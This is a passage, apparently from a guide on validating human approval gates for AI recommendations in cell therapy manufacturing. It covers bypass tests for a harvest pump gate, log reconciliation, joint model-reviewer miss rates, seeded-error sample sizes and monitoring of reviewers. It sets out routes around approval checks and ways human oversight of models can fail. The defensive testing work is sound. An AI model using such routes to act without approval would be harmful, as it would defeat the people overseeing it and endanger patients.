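A complete table of links can still leave out an action. Suppose the plant's staff forgot to list that an engineer can change the feeding limits. The quality unit approved 50 mL, but the engineer can open the database and type 500, and the feed pump will deliver 500 mL. The tests of the five listed actions all pass, so the report shows 100%, but the real gate coverage is five actions out of six, or 83%. More tests of those five actions will not increase the coverage.

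FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* notes that testing all of a program's code does not show that all the necessary functions are there. To find an action missing from the register, engineers have to work backwards from the equipment. They list every command or setting that can run a pump, open a valve or change a batch's status, and check that each has a row. If one does not, the team either records why it is harmless or adds a row.

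Software can help link requirements to tests. In the pilot that Amin describes, a language model proposed three candidate tests for each of 180 requirements. Experts accepted the top suggestion 63% of the time, edited it 28% of the time and rejected it 9% of the time. The average time to write a set fell from 10.1 hours to 6.0. But the model compared the wording of existing requirements and tests, so it could not detect missing requirements.

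In *When To Trust And When To Verify AI-Enabled Validation Systems*, published in Pharmaceutical Online, GSK executive Louie Rayal suggests having AI propose failures that a team may have overlooked and letting the team decide which are credible. This is closer to what testing a gate requires, but Rayal gives no figures on how well it works.

### A small gate as states and transitions

A state model lists the states a gate can be in and the events that move it between them. A simplified harvest gate has four states: the recommendation is awaiting a decision, the recommendation is approved and waiting for its start time, the machine is in a hold that keeps the cells alive with the harvest pump locked, or the pump is running.

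| From | To | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Approved | An eligible supervisor signs |
| Pending | Hold | The supervisor rejects the harvest, or the deadline passes |
| Approved | Running | The start time arrives and every recheck passes |
| Approved | Hold | The approval lapses or a recheck fails |
| Hold | Pending | New data lead to a new recommendation |
| Hold | Running | Two people approve on paper and use the key |

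There are three direct routes to a harvest:

- Pending, approved, running
- Pending, hold, running
- Pending, approved, hold, running

A culture in a hold can also go back to pending. Since there are two ways to get from pending to a hold, each return doubles the number of routes:

Routes with exactly n returns = 3 × 2ⁿ

That gives 3 routes with no return, 6 with one and 12 with two, or 21 in all. Allowing up to ten returns gives 6,141 routes, and with no limit the number is infinite.

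Path coverage is the share of possible routes through the software and procedures that testing has exercised. FDA's *General Principles* treats full path coverage as generally unachievable, because even short programs can have a huge number of routes. It also lists less demanding measures. Decision coverage requires every outcome of every decision to occur at least once, and loop coverage requires tests to run each loop zero, one, two and many times.

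Two test runs are enough to cover all six of this gate's transitions, but they follow only 2 of its 21 routes. One run goes from pending to approved to running. The other goes from pending to a hold, back to pending, to approved, into a second hold, and then to running with the key.

They would also miss a serious fault, the software's failure to cancel an old approval. Suppose a supervisor approves a recommendation, the approval lapses, and the software later makes a new recommendation. If the old approval were still active, the pump could start while the new recommendation was pending. Neither run includes this sequence. Even testing all 21 routes would miss the fault if the tester tried to start the pump only when starting was allowed.

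The tester therefore has to try the transitions missing from the table. Only two rows lead to a running pump. In every other situation (pending, on hold, or approved but too early), the tester sends a start command and checks that the pump stays still. If commands can come from the manufacturing execution system, the pump's panel, an engineer's laptop or the software that made the recommendation, three situations and four sources give 12 tests. An automated test can repeat them at each stop along the 21 routes, and along one much longer route.

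### Trying to get past the gate

The draft Annex 11 calls for extra attention to access rights, product release, error handling and "boundary and negative testing", which means testing at or near a limit and testing what the system should refuse. The main test cases for the harvest gate are listed below.

| Case | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing signature | Send a start command while the recommendation is pending | Pump stays locked |
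| Expired signature | With a window of 13:30 to 15:30, try 13:29, 13:30, 15:30 and 15:31, using a new approval each time | Pump starts only at 13:30 and 15:30 |
| Wrong role | Sign as an operator, as a supervisor with lapsed training, and as the supervisor who entered the cell count | System refuses all three |
| Data changed after signing | Correct the morning count from 1.9 to 1.4 billion cells | Approval lapses |
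| Restart | Cut the power after signing, and again after the harvest | Lock holds, and a used approval stays used |
| Lost connection | Unplug the network just before and just after the start command | Hold begins, or the harvest finishes once |
| Manual operation | Start the pump from its own panel | Pump stays locked without the key |
| Bulk approval | Select 20 recommendations and sign once | System requires a signature for each |
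| Service account | Try to sign with an account that belongs to software | System refuses |

The tester should set the controller and the server to different times when testing expiry, because a controller whose clock runs 20 minutes slow will accept an approval that expires at 15:30 until 15:50. Under the draft Annex 11, only an administrator with no part in GMP work could change the system time, and the change would have to appear in the audit trail.

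The wrong-role test also needs a version in which the approver loses the role after signing but before the pump starts. The final recheck should catch this.

Restoring a backup can allow an approval to be used twice. Suppose the harvest runs at 14:00, the server fails at 14:30, and staff restore it from a copy made at 13:00. The restored server will show the approval as unused. The draft would have companies test that they can restore and open data, but that test would not find this problem. The controller should keep its own list of used approval numbers, and the tester should try to reuse one after a restore.

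The draft Annex 11, like eCFR's *Part 11* (1997), allows a shorter login for consecutive signatures, but the person must still sign each record. A bulk-approval button that applies one signature to 20 harvests would therefore not produce valid authorizations.

A service account lets one program log in to another. The harvest software may need one to read cell counts and submit its recommendations, but these accounts can easily end up with more rights than they need. The tester should log in with the service account and try to sign, start the pump and edit the limits. The draft treats shared accounts that can change data as a violation of data integrity and would limit users to the access their job requires.

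Some routes around an approval gate involve no software. Testing the pump won't reveal whether an operator can open a clamp and let the culture drain into a bag. The best way to find such routes is probably to stand beside the vessel with an experienced operator and ask how they would get the cells out if the pump didn't respond.

Paper approvals also need testing. When an electronic record is signed on paper, the draft suggests printing the record's hash on the signature page. The tester can then change the record and check that its hash no longer matches the printed one.

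### Why a single enforcement point helps

A plant could pass all of these tests and still have an unguarded route. FDA's *General Principles* warns that tests may find no errors because they were superficial. Suppose a fault appears only when the network fails between the last recheck and the start of the pump, which happens in one run out of 10,000. A thousand random test runs would have about a 90% chance of missing it.

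FDA describes statistical testing, which generates large numbers of random inputs based on expected, hazardous or malicious use. This can uncover combinations that nobody planned for. But it can only combine the commands and connections that the testers included, so a forgotten maintenance port would stay untested however many tests were run.

The design of the gate can do more than extra testing to prevent actions from running without approval. Suppose each of the four sources of start commands has its own code to check seven conditions: the batch, the vessel, the approver, the time, the data, any earlier use of the approval, and whether the equipment is ready. Engineers then have to keep 28 checks correct, and a fifth source added later might have no checks.

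If all four sources have to go through one check beside the pump, there are seven conditions and four connections to verify. Seven yes-or-no conditions have 128 combinations, and an automated test can try them all. The pump should start in one of them and stay locked in the other 127. It no longer matters which of the 6,141 routes a command took, because every route ends at the same check. The remaining work is mostly checking the wiring, and an electrician can confirm that the pump's motor gets power only through the controller that runs the check.

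This argument has limits in the design that divides the checks between two systems. The controller relies on the single-use pass it receives, so the pump will run even if the manufacturing execution system issues a pass to the wrong person. That system therefore needs a single place that issues passes, tested in the same way. The emergency key remains a second way to run the pump. A fault in a single check would affect every harvest, although one short piece of code is much easier to inspect than four.

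### From installation to routine use

Manufacturers usually divide this work into three stages. Installation qualification confirms that the right equipment and software are installed with the right settings. Operational qualification tests whether they work as specified, and performance qualification tests whether they keep working under routine conditions. FDA's *General Principles* accepts these stages as a legitimate way to organize validation at the user's site, but notes that many software specialists may not know the terms.

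For a review gate, installation qualification covers the software versions, the wiring, the clocks and the list of user accounts. The draft Annex 11 would require checking the installation before any testing starts. The list of accounts needs particular attention because an administrator account left behind by a supplier could invalidate every later test.

The state and bypass tests belong in operational qualification, on the equipment the plant will use. For performance qualification, the plant could run the whole process without patient cells, with its own supervisors on every shift. A simulated harvest at 3 a.m. would show whether anyone responds to the approval request. FDA recommends testing for long enough to expose hidden faults and checking that users respond properly to alarms and error messages.

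A supplier's tests do not replace this work, because a gate that works at ten other plants might fail at this one if somebody has set the harvest approval to "optional". FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) comes from the agency's drug, biologics and veterinary centres, so it is closer to cell therapy than the device guidance. As MasterControl explains it, a workflow such as a batch record is an intended use of the computer system, and the company has to validate that use as well as the system.

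FDA's *General Principles* points out that a small change can affect the whole system, and recommends regression testing, which means rerunning earlier tests to find unintended effects. A new controller version or user role should trigger the bypass tests. A retrained harvest model needs its own tests, but the gate's test results should still hold if the gate handles the new model's recommendations in the same way. If the update also lets the model send a new command, the register needs another row for that command.

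The EU rules for these stages are being rewritten. GMP Publishing's *EMA* (2026) puts the first draft of a revised Annex 15, which covers qualification and validation, in December 2026 and the final text in April 2028. Annex 11 was still in progress on 25 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad*.

### What computer software assurance changes

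FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), finalised in February, recommends this risk-based approach to testing production and quality software at medical device companies. It does not cover the manufacture of drugs or biologics. The FDA centre that regulates cell and gene therapies helped to write it because that centre also regulates some devices.

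Drug makers are borrowing the approach anyway. Rayal describes cutting long documents that repeat what the test scripts already show, while keeping the risk assessments, test results, approvals and links to requirements. FDA's planned guidance on AI in drug manufacturing may clarify the position.

Under the device guidance, a function has a high process risk if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably endangers safety. Companies may choose scripted tests, with written steps and expected results, for these functions and unscripted tests for others, but FDA allows either kind for any function if it suits the risk. In error guessing, one type of unscripted test, testers use their experience of past failures to look for weak points. Scripted and unscripted tests both seem worthwhile for a gate, because a script makes a test repeatable and an experienced tester may try something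 the script leaves out.

FDA's examples show why a company has to rate each function's risk in the setting where the function is used. In one, a company buying software to manage products that don't meet specification decides that a failure of the electronic signature function could break the rules but would not endanger safety. It therefore tests the function only by having users work through realistic scenarios. At a harvest gate, the same function unlocks a pump, and a failure could destroy a patient's treatment, so it needs the more rigorous testing.

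In another pair of FDA examples, a hypothetical manufacturer rates software that orders and delivers materials as intermediate risk if a qualified person checks the materials before use, and as high risk if the software also does the checking. By that reasoning, a reviewer lowers the risk of the harvest model. But the gate guarantees that the review takes place, so the gate itself should be rated high risk. The example also assumes that the person will notice the wrong materials, and the evidence on catch rates suggests that a plant should measure how often its reviewers catch errors before relying on their checks.

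FDA asks companies to consider reasonably foreseeable failures, even unlikely ones, and gives a power cut as an example. That is a good reason to keep the restart test even if the plant rarely loses power.

Drug makers also have to fit the guidance to their own risk framework. RAPS reports that commenters on the draft wanted it to follow ICH Q9 more closely, but the final version divides risk into high and not high.

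Regulators' expectations for test records also differ between regions. FDA encourages companies to use system logs and other digital records as evidence instead of paper or screenshots. The draft Annex 11 calls for completed test scripts, with screenshots where relevant. A plant that sells in both regions would be wise to keep scripts for its gate tests, and automated testing can produce them with little extra work.

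### Matching every action to an approval

Once the gate is in use, the plant can check for actions that ran without approval through log reconciliation. Software matches every executed action to exactly one earlier valid approval, and staff investigate any mismatch. The list of actions should come from the pump controllers, because the system that records approvals would have no record of a harvest that bypassed it.

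The records below are invented, and all the times come from one central clock.

| Pump run | Approval | Signed | Valid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel 3 at 14:02 | No. 101 | 09:00 | 13:30 to 15:30 | Match |
| Vessel 5 at 12:20 | No. 102 | 08:10 | 10:00 to 12:00 | Approval had expired |
| Vessel 5 at 12:50 | None left | | | No approval |
| Vessel 8 at 15:10 | No. 104 | 15:25 | 15:00 to 17:00 | Signed after the pump started |
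| None for vessel 7 | No. 103 | 10:30 | 15:00 to 17:00 | Approval not used |

Only one of the four pump runs has a valid matching approval. Comparing the totals would not reveal this, because there are also four approvals.

The first run on vessel 5 suggests that the controller didn't check the expiry time or had a slow clock. Either fault could affect other vessels, so the plant should stop relying on the gate until staff know the cause. The second run may have come from a repeated command after a lost reply, in which case the pump will have collected almost nothing.

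For vessel 8, investigators should check the key log. If two people approved the harvest on paper at 15:05 during a network failure and someone entered the approval at 15:25, the harvest was approved but recorded late. If there is no paper approval, somebody harvested a patient's cells before getting the signature.

The unused approval for vessel 7 may just mean that the culture went into a hold. But someone may also have drained the vessel by hand, so an investigator should check its weight.

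The draft Annex 11 would generally require companies to have someone not directly involved in the work review audit trails before batch release. It encourages the use of software tools, which are well suited to reconciliation. A plant with 500 harvests a year could reconcile them all automatically and have people review only the mismatches. The logs would also have to include commands sent by software, because the draft's audit trail covers manual actions and could omit them.

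A clean reconciliation does not prove that the lock works, because the logs will match even with a broken lock if staff always wait for approval. The plant should therefore also send an unapproved start command to an empty vessel from time to time, and check that the pump stays still and the refusal appears in the log.

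## Measuring the errors that pass both model and reviewer

A gate that blocks every unapproved action still lets through the errors that reviewers approve. The joint miss rate is the share of all recommendations that are wrong and take effect after the gate. No cell therapy manufacturer appears to have published its rate, so the numbers below are illustrative.

When a person reviews every recommendation, the calculation is short:

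Joint miss rate = model's error rate × chance that the reviewer approves a wrong recommendation

If a harvest model is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers approve one in five of its errors, the joint miss rate is 0.4%. A plant with 500 harvests a year would carry out about two wrong recommendations a year. The rate leaves out good recommendations that reviewers reject or change for the worse, so the plant has to count those separately.

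### When people review only some cases

Under partial review, every error in an unreviewed case takes effect. The formula therefore has two parts:

Joint miss rate = (1 − r) × u + r × v × (1 − c)

Here r is the review rate, u is the error rate among unreviewed cases, v is the error rate among reviewed cases, and c is the catch rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 deviations with accurate confidence scores, r was 20%, u was 1%, v was 10% and c was 60%. Unreviewed and reviewed cases each contribute 0.8%, for a total of 1.6%. Half of the errors that took effect had never reached the reviewer, so even a perfect reviewer could only have halved the rate.

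*You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate*, by Kayla Britt in Pharmaceutical Online, describes how an error can pass both model and reviewer. An AI agent checks batch records and sends only the exceptions to quality staff. It compares a result with a limit from a current, approved document for the wrong strength of the product. The result falls within that limit, so the agent does not flag it, and quality staff approve the record. Even reviewers who catch every error the agent flags could miss this one.

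To estimate u, a company has to give people a random sample of the cases they would normally skip.

Some systems use a second model to decide which cases people see. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a paper on labelling historical documents, accepts an answer when two models agree and sends disagreements to people. If each model is wrong in 5% of cases, both are wrong in 0.25%, provided they fail independently, a condition the paper makes clear.

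Different models can fail on the same cases. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 deliberately difficult patient cases, and all seven failed the same 11. On one hip X-ray, they all missed the same second fracture. No system reported low confidence on a case it failed, so sending low-confidence cases to a person would not have caught these failures. Agreement between models is probably more reliable in routine work.

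### When model and reviewer fail on the same cases

A person and a model can also find the same cases difficult. The table shows 1,000 deviations, all of which a person reviews.

| | Routine deviations | Unusual deviations | All deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Model's errors | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Chance that the reviewer misses an error | 5% | 50% | 9.5% (average over cases) |
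| Errors that take effect | 0.45 | 5.5 | About 6 |

Suppose the company seeds errors at random across these deviations and finds that the reviewer misses 9.5% of them on average. Multiplying that by the model's 2% error rate predicts that about two errors per 1,000 cases will take effect. The actual number is about six, because the model makes more than half its errors in the unusual cases, where the reviewer is most likely to miss them.

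The correct formula has an extra term:

Joint miss rate = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for the model also tend to be hard for the reviewer. In the table, it is about 0.4 percentage points, twice the product of the averages.

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applied this reasoning to software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. In its worked example, 10% of cancers in ordinary practice are difficult to see, and readers using the software miss 18.9% of all cancers. Reducing the software's misses tenfold on easy cancers lowers that figure to 18.7%, while the same reduction on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, even though they are a ninth as common.

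The difference arises because readers do nearly as well on easy cancers even when the software fails. For a harvest model, this suggests improving the model first on the cultures that supervisors find hardest to judge, even if that barely changes its average error.

The share of missed cancers also depends on the mix of cases. With the same readers and software, it rises to 23.5% in a trial where 20% of the cancers are difficult. A plant that tests its reviewers on unusually hard cases should therefore report a catch rate for each type of case and weight those rates by how many errors of each type the model makes.

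Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes measuring the overlap directly by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the model's own errors by the miss rate on errors seeded independently of the model. A ratio of 1 means the model's and reviewer's failures are unrelated. In the table, the reviewer misses about 30% of the model's own errors and 9.5% of the seeded ones, so the ratio is about 3. Ghanem's article is about software security and reports no experiment, but the measure would work just as well for a review gate. To calculate it, the company needs both seeded errors and a set of mistakes that the model really made.

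### How many seeded errors a test needs

Suppose a reviewer catches a share c of wrong recommendations. The chance of catching two in a row is c × c, and the chance of catching all n errors in a test is cⁿ. A perfect result is convincing only if a reviewer at the lowest acceptable catch rate would rarely achieve it. At 95% confidence, "rarely" means 5% of the time:

cⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the number of seeded errors:

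n = ln(0.05) / ln(c)

For a catch rate of 95%, this is −2.996 divided by −0.0513, or 58.4, so the test needs 59 errors. Quality Digest calls the formula the success run theorem and describes it as one of the most common ways to justify sample sizes in pass-or-fail testing.

| Catch rate to support | Seeded errors needed, with none missed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

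FDA's *Guidance for Industry*, a draft on removing white cells from donated blood, set 95% confidence of 95% conformity as the aim for meeting product specifications. This precedent does not make a 95% catch rate safe enough for harvesting. If the model's and reviewer's errors are independent, that catch rate gives a joint miss rate of 0.1% when the model is wrong 2% of the time and 1% when it is wrong 20% of the time.

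A test that allows no misses fails many good reviewers. A reviewer who catches 99% of errors has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59 seeded errors. If the company allows one miss, it needs 93 to support the same claim, but this reviewer's chance of passing rises from 55% to 76%.

The company has to choose the rule before the test starts. A reviewer who catches exactly 95% of errors has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-error test in one attempt, but about a 14% chance of passing at least once in three. America's Blood Centers' *Overview of FDA Responses* (2025) reports similar advice from FDA for automated blood collection, which is to set a statistical plan in advance that states how many consecutive collections to test and how many failures to allow.

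The formula also treats each seeded error as an independent trial. If all 59 are deviation summaries that omit a temperature drop, the reviewer will soon learn to look for temperature drops, and the test will show little about whether the reviewer catches other errors.

Reviewers also have to check the correct recommendations in the test. If 10% of the cases are wrong, as in typical tests of vial inspectors, a test with 59 errors needs 590 cases. At ten minutes per case, one reviewer would need 98 hours. Raising the share of errors to 25% cuts this to 39 hours, but reviewers who see that many errors may become unusually suspicious.

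### Why a plant cannot wait for real errors

Real errors occur too rarely to replace seeded ones for testing reviewers. A tool that makes 200 recommendations a month and is wrong 2% of the time produces four errors a month, so collecting 59 takes about 15 months. At an error rate of 0.2%, it takes about 12 years.

Even then, an error that a reviewer missed looks like any other approval. The company would need experts to recheck all 200 cases each month to find the four wrong ones.

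Harvest errors are even scarcer. A plant with 500 harvests a year and a 2% error rate would need about six years to collect 59 errors, and about 30 years to collect 59 for each of five supervisors. At the same error rate, a hospital that makes 50 batches a year would need 59 years. The staff, the process and the model would change long before then.

Pooling seeded-test results across reviewers improves the estimate of their average catch rate more than the estimate for any one reviewer. If five supervisors each catch all 12 seeded errors, the 60 results together support an average catch rate of at least 95%, but each supervisor's 12 results support a rate of only at least about 78%. A supervisor who catches 80% of errors has a 7% chance of catching all 12, and may be the only reviewer on the night shift.

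A small plant could seed 14 errors, claim a catch rate of 80% instead of 95%, and add a check that doesn't depend on the supervisor's judgement. For harvests, a confirmatory cell count is the obvious choice, because the plant can test its counting method on hundreds of donor samples without waiting for a bad forecast.

For deviations, the company can also measure the joint miss rate directly by having experts reclassify a random sample of final decisions blind. This avoids the covariance problem because the experts count the errors that got through both the model and the reviewer. A sample of 299 cases with no errors would support a rate below 1%, and 2,995 would support a rate below 0.1%. At 200 cases a month, the larger sample would take about 15 months.

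### Replayed batches, simulation and pooled sites

A plant can get more cases by replaying old batches as if they were live. Egan and colleagues tested their harvest forecast this way, and a plant could add a supervisor to the replay. The supervisor would see only what was known at 08:00 on day 8 and would have to accept, change or reject the model's forecast.

Replay is useful because it includes the model's own mistakes, which the company needs to measure how often the reviewer misses them too. The estimate may be rough, though. If a supervisor misses 6 of 20 real model errors, the measured miss rate is 30%, but the true rate could be from about 12% to 54%.

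Replay also cannot show what would have happened if staff had harvested a day later, so it is mostly impossible to know whether waiting would have given the patient better cells. It can test whether a supervisor notices a bad forecast of the cell count, because the record contains the later counts. Supervisors may remember an unusual batch, so someone who did not work on that batch should review the replay.

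Simulation can supply events that are rare in the records, such as a pump failure on a night when a bubble is also disturbing the glucose reading. But the simulated cells grow according to equations that somebody chose. If the harvest model uses the same equations, it will predict the simulated cultures very well, but that accuracy will show little about how well it predicts real ones. The draft Annex 22 from PIC/S advises against generating test data or labels unless the company can fully justify it. Simulation therefore seems better for training supervisors and testing their response to faults than for proving that a forecast is accurate.

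Pooling results from several sites is the fastest way to get more real errors. Ten hospitals that use the same model and procedure will collect them ten times as fast as one. But if one hospital contributes 50 of 59 caught errors and another contributes 9, the second hospital's results alone support a catch rate of only about 72%. Pooling makes sense when the sites have the same screens, training and type of product, and each site also runs a small test of its own.

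Replay and pooling together are probably the best that a small autologous manufacturer can do, but neither is likely to support a claim of 99% for each supervisor.

### Subgroups, correct answers and independent data

A good overall result can hide a weak subgroup. America's Blood Centers' *Flowcharts- Apheresis Collections Licensure Routes & Validation Data* (2024) describes testing 60 consecutive platelet components with no failures, for instance 20 each from single, double and triple collections. Together, the 60 results support a conformity rate of 95%, but the 20 results for any one collection type support only 86%.

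A plant that wants to support a 95% detection rate in each of four subgroups needs 59 seeded errors per subgroup, or 236 in total. It should use them where a miss would do the most harm. For deviations, serious events wrongly rated "minor" should have their own group, while minor events wrongly rated "major" may need only a small sample. For harvests, slow-growing cultures are a sensible group because their forecasts may be wrong in a different way from those for other cultures.

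The test also needs accurate labels. Suppose a model gets 2% of yes-or-no classifications wrong, and the experts who label the test cases independently get 2% wrong. The model will disagree with the labels in about 4% of cases, and it will be right in half of those. A reviewer who accepts the model's correct answer in one of these cases will appear to have missed an error.

PIC/S suggests checking labels with several independent experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. For a harvest forecast, a later cell count can provide the answer, although counting has its own error. For deviations, two experts could classify each case separately and a third could settle disagreements. The company should keep the disputed cases in the test, because they are likely to be the hardest and removing them would make both the model and the reviewer look better.

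Test data is harder to keep independent when a company has few batches. The draft would have companies set test data aside before training or collect it afterwards, restrict access to it, record how often they use it, and keep developers from seeing it. A small organisation that cannot separate developers from the test data could have anyone who has seen it work on the model only alongside a colleague who has not.

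All the readings from one patient should go into either the training set or the test set. If half of a FACER run's glucose readings were used for training and the rest for testing, the model would be tested on a patient whose data it was trained on, so the test would not measure its errors on new patients.

Reviewers need new cases for the same reason. Ghanem recommends keeping test sets confidential and rotating them so that nobody can prepare for them. If a plant seeds the same ten altered deviations every year, the results will eventually reflect how well staff remember those cases rather than how well they detect errors.

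### Comparing the gate with the process it replaces

A joint miss rate of 1% may be a great improvement or a step backwards, depending on how people performed without the software. Suppose quality staff working alone misclassify 3% of deviations. A new model misclassifies 5%, and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, which leaves a joint miss rate of 1%. But the reviewers also change 1% of the model's correct answers to wrong ones, which brings the total error rate to just under 2%. The new process is still better than staff working alone, but by about one percentage point rather than two.

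A company would need about 3,800 deviations handled by each process to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 3% to 2%. It would need fewer if both processes handled the same cases, with different reviewers so that nobody sees a case twice. A small plant is unlikely to reach even that smaller number, and may only be able to show that the new process is not dramatically worse.

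The comparison should also cover individual reviewers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without computer help. They warn that computer aids can make decisions worse and that common ways of assessing the aids can miss this. At a gate, average performance could improve because inexperienced reviewers do better, even while the software distracts an expert from something they would have noticed alone. Testing each reviewer with and without recommendations would show this, if the plant had enough cases.

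### Monitoring the gate in use

Most plants will look first at the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change. Collecting it takes no extra work, but a fall can have more than one cause. The table shows two possible explanations for a drop from 3% to 1% at one gate, assuming that reviewers never override a correct recommendation.

| | Before | Model improved | Reviewers stopped checking |
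|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate | 4% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Catch rate | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Override rate | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Joint miss rate | 1% | 0.3% | 3% |

The override rate is the same in the last two columns, but the joint miss rate is nine times as high in the last one. Given 20 seeded errors, a reviewer would catch about 15 if the model had improved and about 5 if checking had collapsed. A third, more innocent possibility is that reviewers have stopped rejecting good recommendations.

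Ghanem suggests comparing the override rate with the model's measured error rate, and argues that a person who never overrides a model with known errors is not really reviewing it. That is too harsh for a small plant. Suppose a supervisor sees 100 harvest recommendations a year, 2% of them are wrong, and the supervisor catches 75% of the errors. There is still a 22% chance that the supervisor will make no correct override all year.

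A control chart can help separate real changes from chance. It flags results outside the range a stable process would normally produce, usually three standard deviations either side of the average. Pharmaceutical Online recommends establishing baseline rates for each failure type and each input class before monitoring begins.

Small numbers limit what the chart can show. If reviewers override an average of four recommendations a month, the standard deviation is about two and the lower limit falls below zero, so even a month with no overrides would not count as a signal. Over three months, the average is 12 and the lower limit is about 1.6, so a quarter with one override or none should be investigated.

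Review time has the same ambiguity, because reviewers get faster with practice. A more useful measure is whether they had time to look at the evidence. If the alarm log takes two minutes to read and a reviewer approves a deviation after 20 seconds without opening it, practice doesn't explain the speed. The system could record which files the reviewer opened, although a reviewer who knows this may open them without reading them.

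Input monitoring can give an earlier warning because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing an error. It checks for data drift, the FDA draft on AI's term for new inputs that differ from the model's training data. For example, a harvest model might have been trained on cultures that started with at least 85% living cells. If a new hospital regularly sends material at 70%, the plant can see the difference before the first forecast goes wrong. The plant could then send every forecast from that hospital to a person and require a cell count. Drift does not prove that the model is wrong, and a model can also fail on inputs that look normal.

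Seeded tests should continue after the gate enters service. A company could seed five errors a month for each deviation reviewer and investigate if someone misses two or more. A reviewer who catches 95% of errors would trigger an investigation in about 2% of months. If the catch rate fell to 50%, the chance in a given month would rise to 81%. Over a year, the 60 errors would also be enough to support a 95% catch rate if the reviewer missed none and the rate stayed the same.

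When a wrong recommendation gets through, the company has to find where the error began. In Britt's example, the cause was how the system chose its source document, so retraining the model or telling quality staff to be more careful would not fix it.

### The classifier at the packaging site

The deviation classifier that Sachin Bhandari describes in Pharmaceutical Online shows how an error can escape review for months. The tool rated the risk of each deviation, asked the person reporting it a few questions, and drafted content for the corrective and preventive action, the plan for fixing the problem and preventing a recurrence. It was trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site. At a packaging site, where it did not find familiar words such as "sterile", it rated every deviation low or medium risk, including some that were high risk.

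Each rating looked reasonable to the quality team that approved it. The error appeared only when a periodic review compared a few months of results.

A seeded test might well have missed the problem. The company would probably have based the test's wrong recommendations on the records it knew best, those of the sterile site. Reviewers could have caught all 59 and still approved the packaging site's ratings, because they had no reason to think this "medium" was wrong.

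The sample-size formula gives a rough estimate of how quickly the trend could have exposed the error. If 10% of deviations elsewhere are high risk, a run of 29 with no high ratings would happen by chance less than 5% of the time. A site with 20 deviations a month would reach 29 in about six weeks. But packaging may involve fewer serious events. If the true share is 2%, the same threshold requires 149 deviations, which would take that site more than seven months.

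An odd trend is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not show which ratings are wrong. A company that compares 20 sites at this level should expect about one to look odd by chance. The next step is to have experts reclassify a sample from the site without seeing the model's answers.

Input monitoring could have given the company reason to check the tool sooner, because the share of descriptions containing words the model recognized would have dropped in the first week at the new site. The company's new change-control rule provides an opportunity to test the tool on a new site's past deviations before anyone uses it there.

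### Retesting after a change

In Med Device Online's *CSV Assumes The AI System Sits Still — It Doesn't*, Bhandari argues that the rules of computer system validation were written for software that does not change, whereas AI does. In the packaging case, however, nothing in the account suggests that the model itself had changed, only that the company had changed where it used the model. Freezing the software, as the draft Annex 22 would require, does not prevent such a change in use.

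The draft would require companies to evaluate any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, and to justify any decision not to retest. Tests of a review gate also have to cover the reviewers.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model version | The model's error rate, and reviewers on the new version's own mistakes |
| New site or patient group | The model on cases from that site or group, and reviewers on errors seeded in them |
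| New growth medium or sensor | Forecast accuracy, and whether the inputs still fall within the tested range |
| New screen layout | Reviewers' catch rate and review time |
| New reviewer or shift pattern | That person's catch rate, or the catch rate on that shift |

Ghanem recommends measuring the overlap between model and reviewer errors again after every model update, because an update can change which errors the model makes. Suppose the old version tended to overestimate the growth of slow cultures, and supervisors learned to distrust those forecasts. If the new version underestimates the growth of fast cultures instead, that experience may not help supervisors catch its errors, even if it makes fewer errors overall.

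Frequent updates can therefore require more testing than their benefits justify. With four new versions a year and a 59-error test for each, every reviewer would have to check 236 seeded errors, plus the good recommendations mixed in with them. A small plant might do better to skip an update unless it corrects an error that matters to its own patients.
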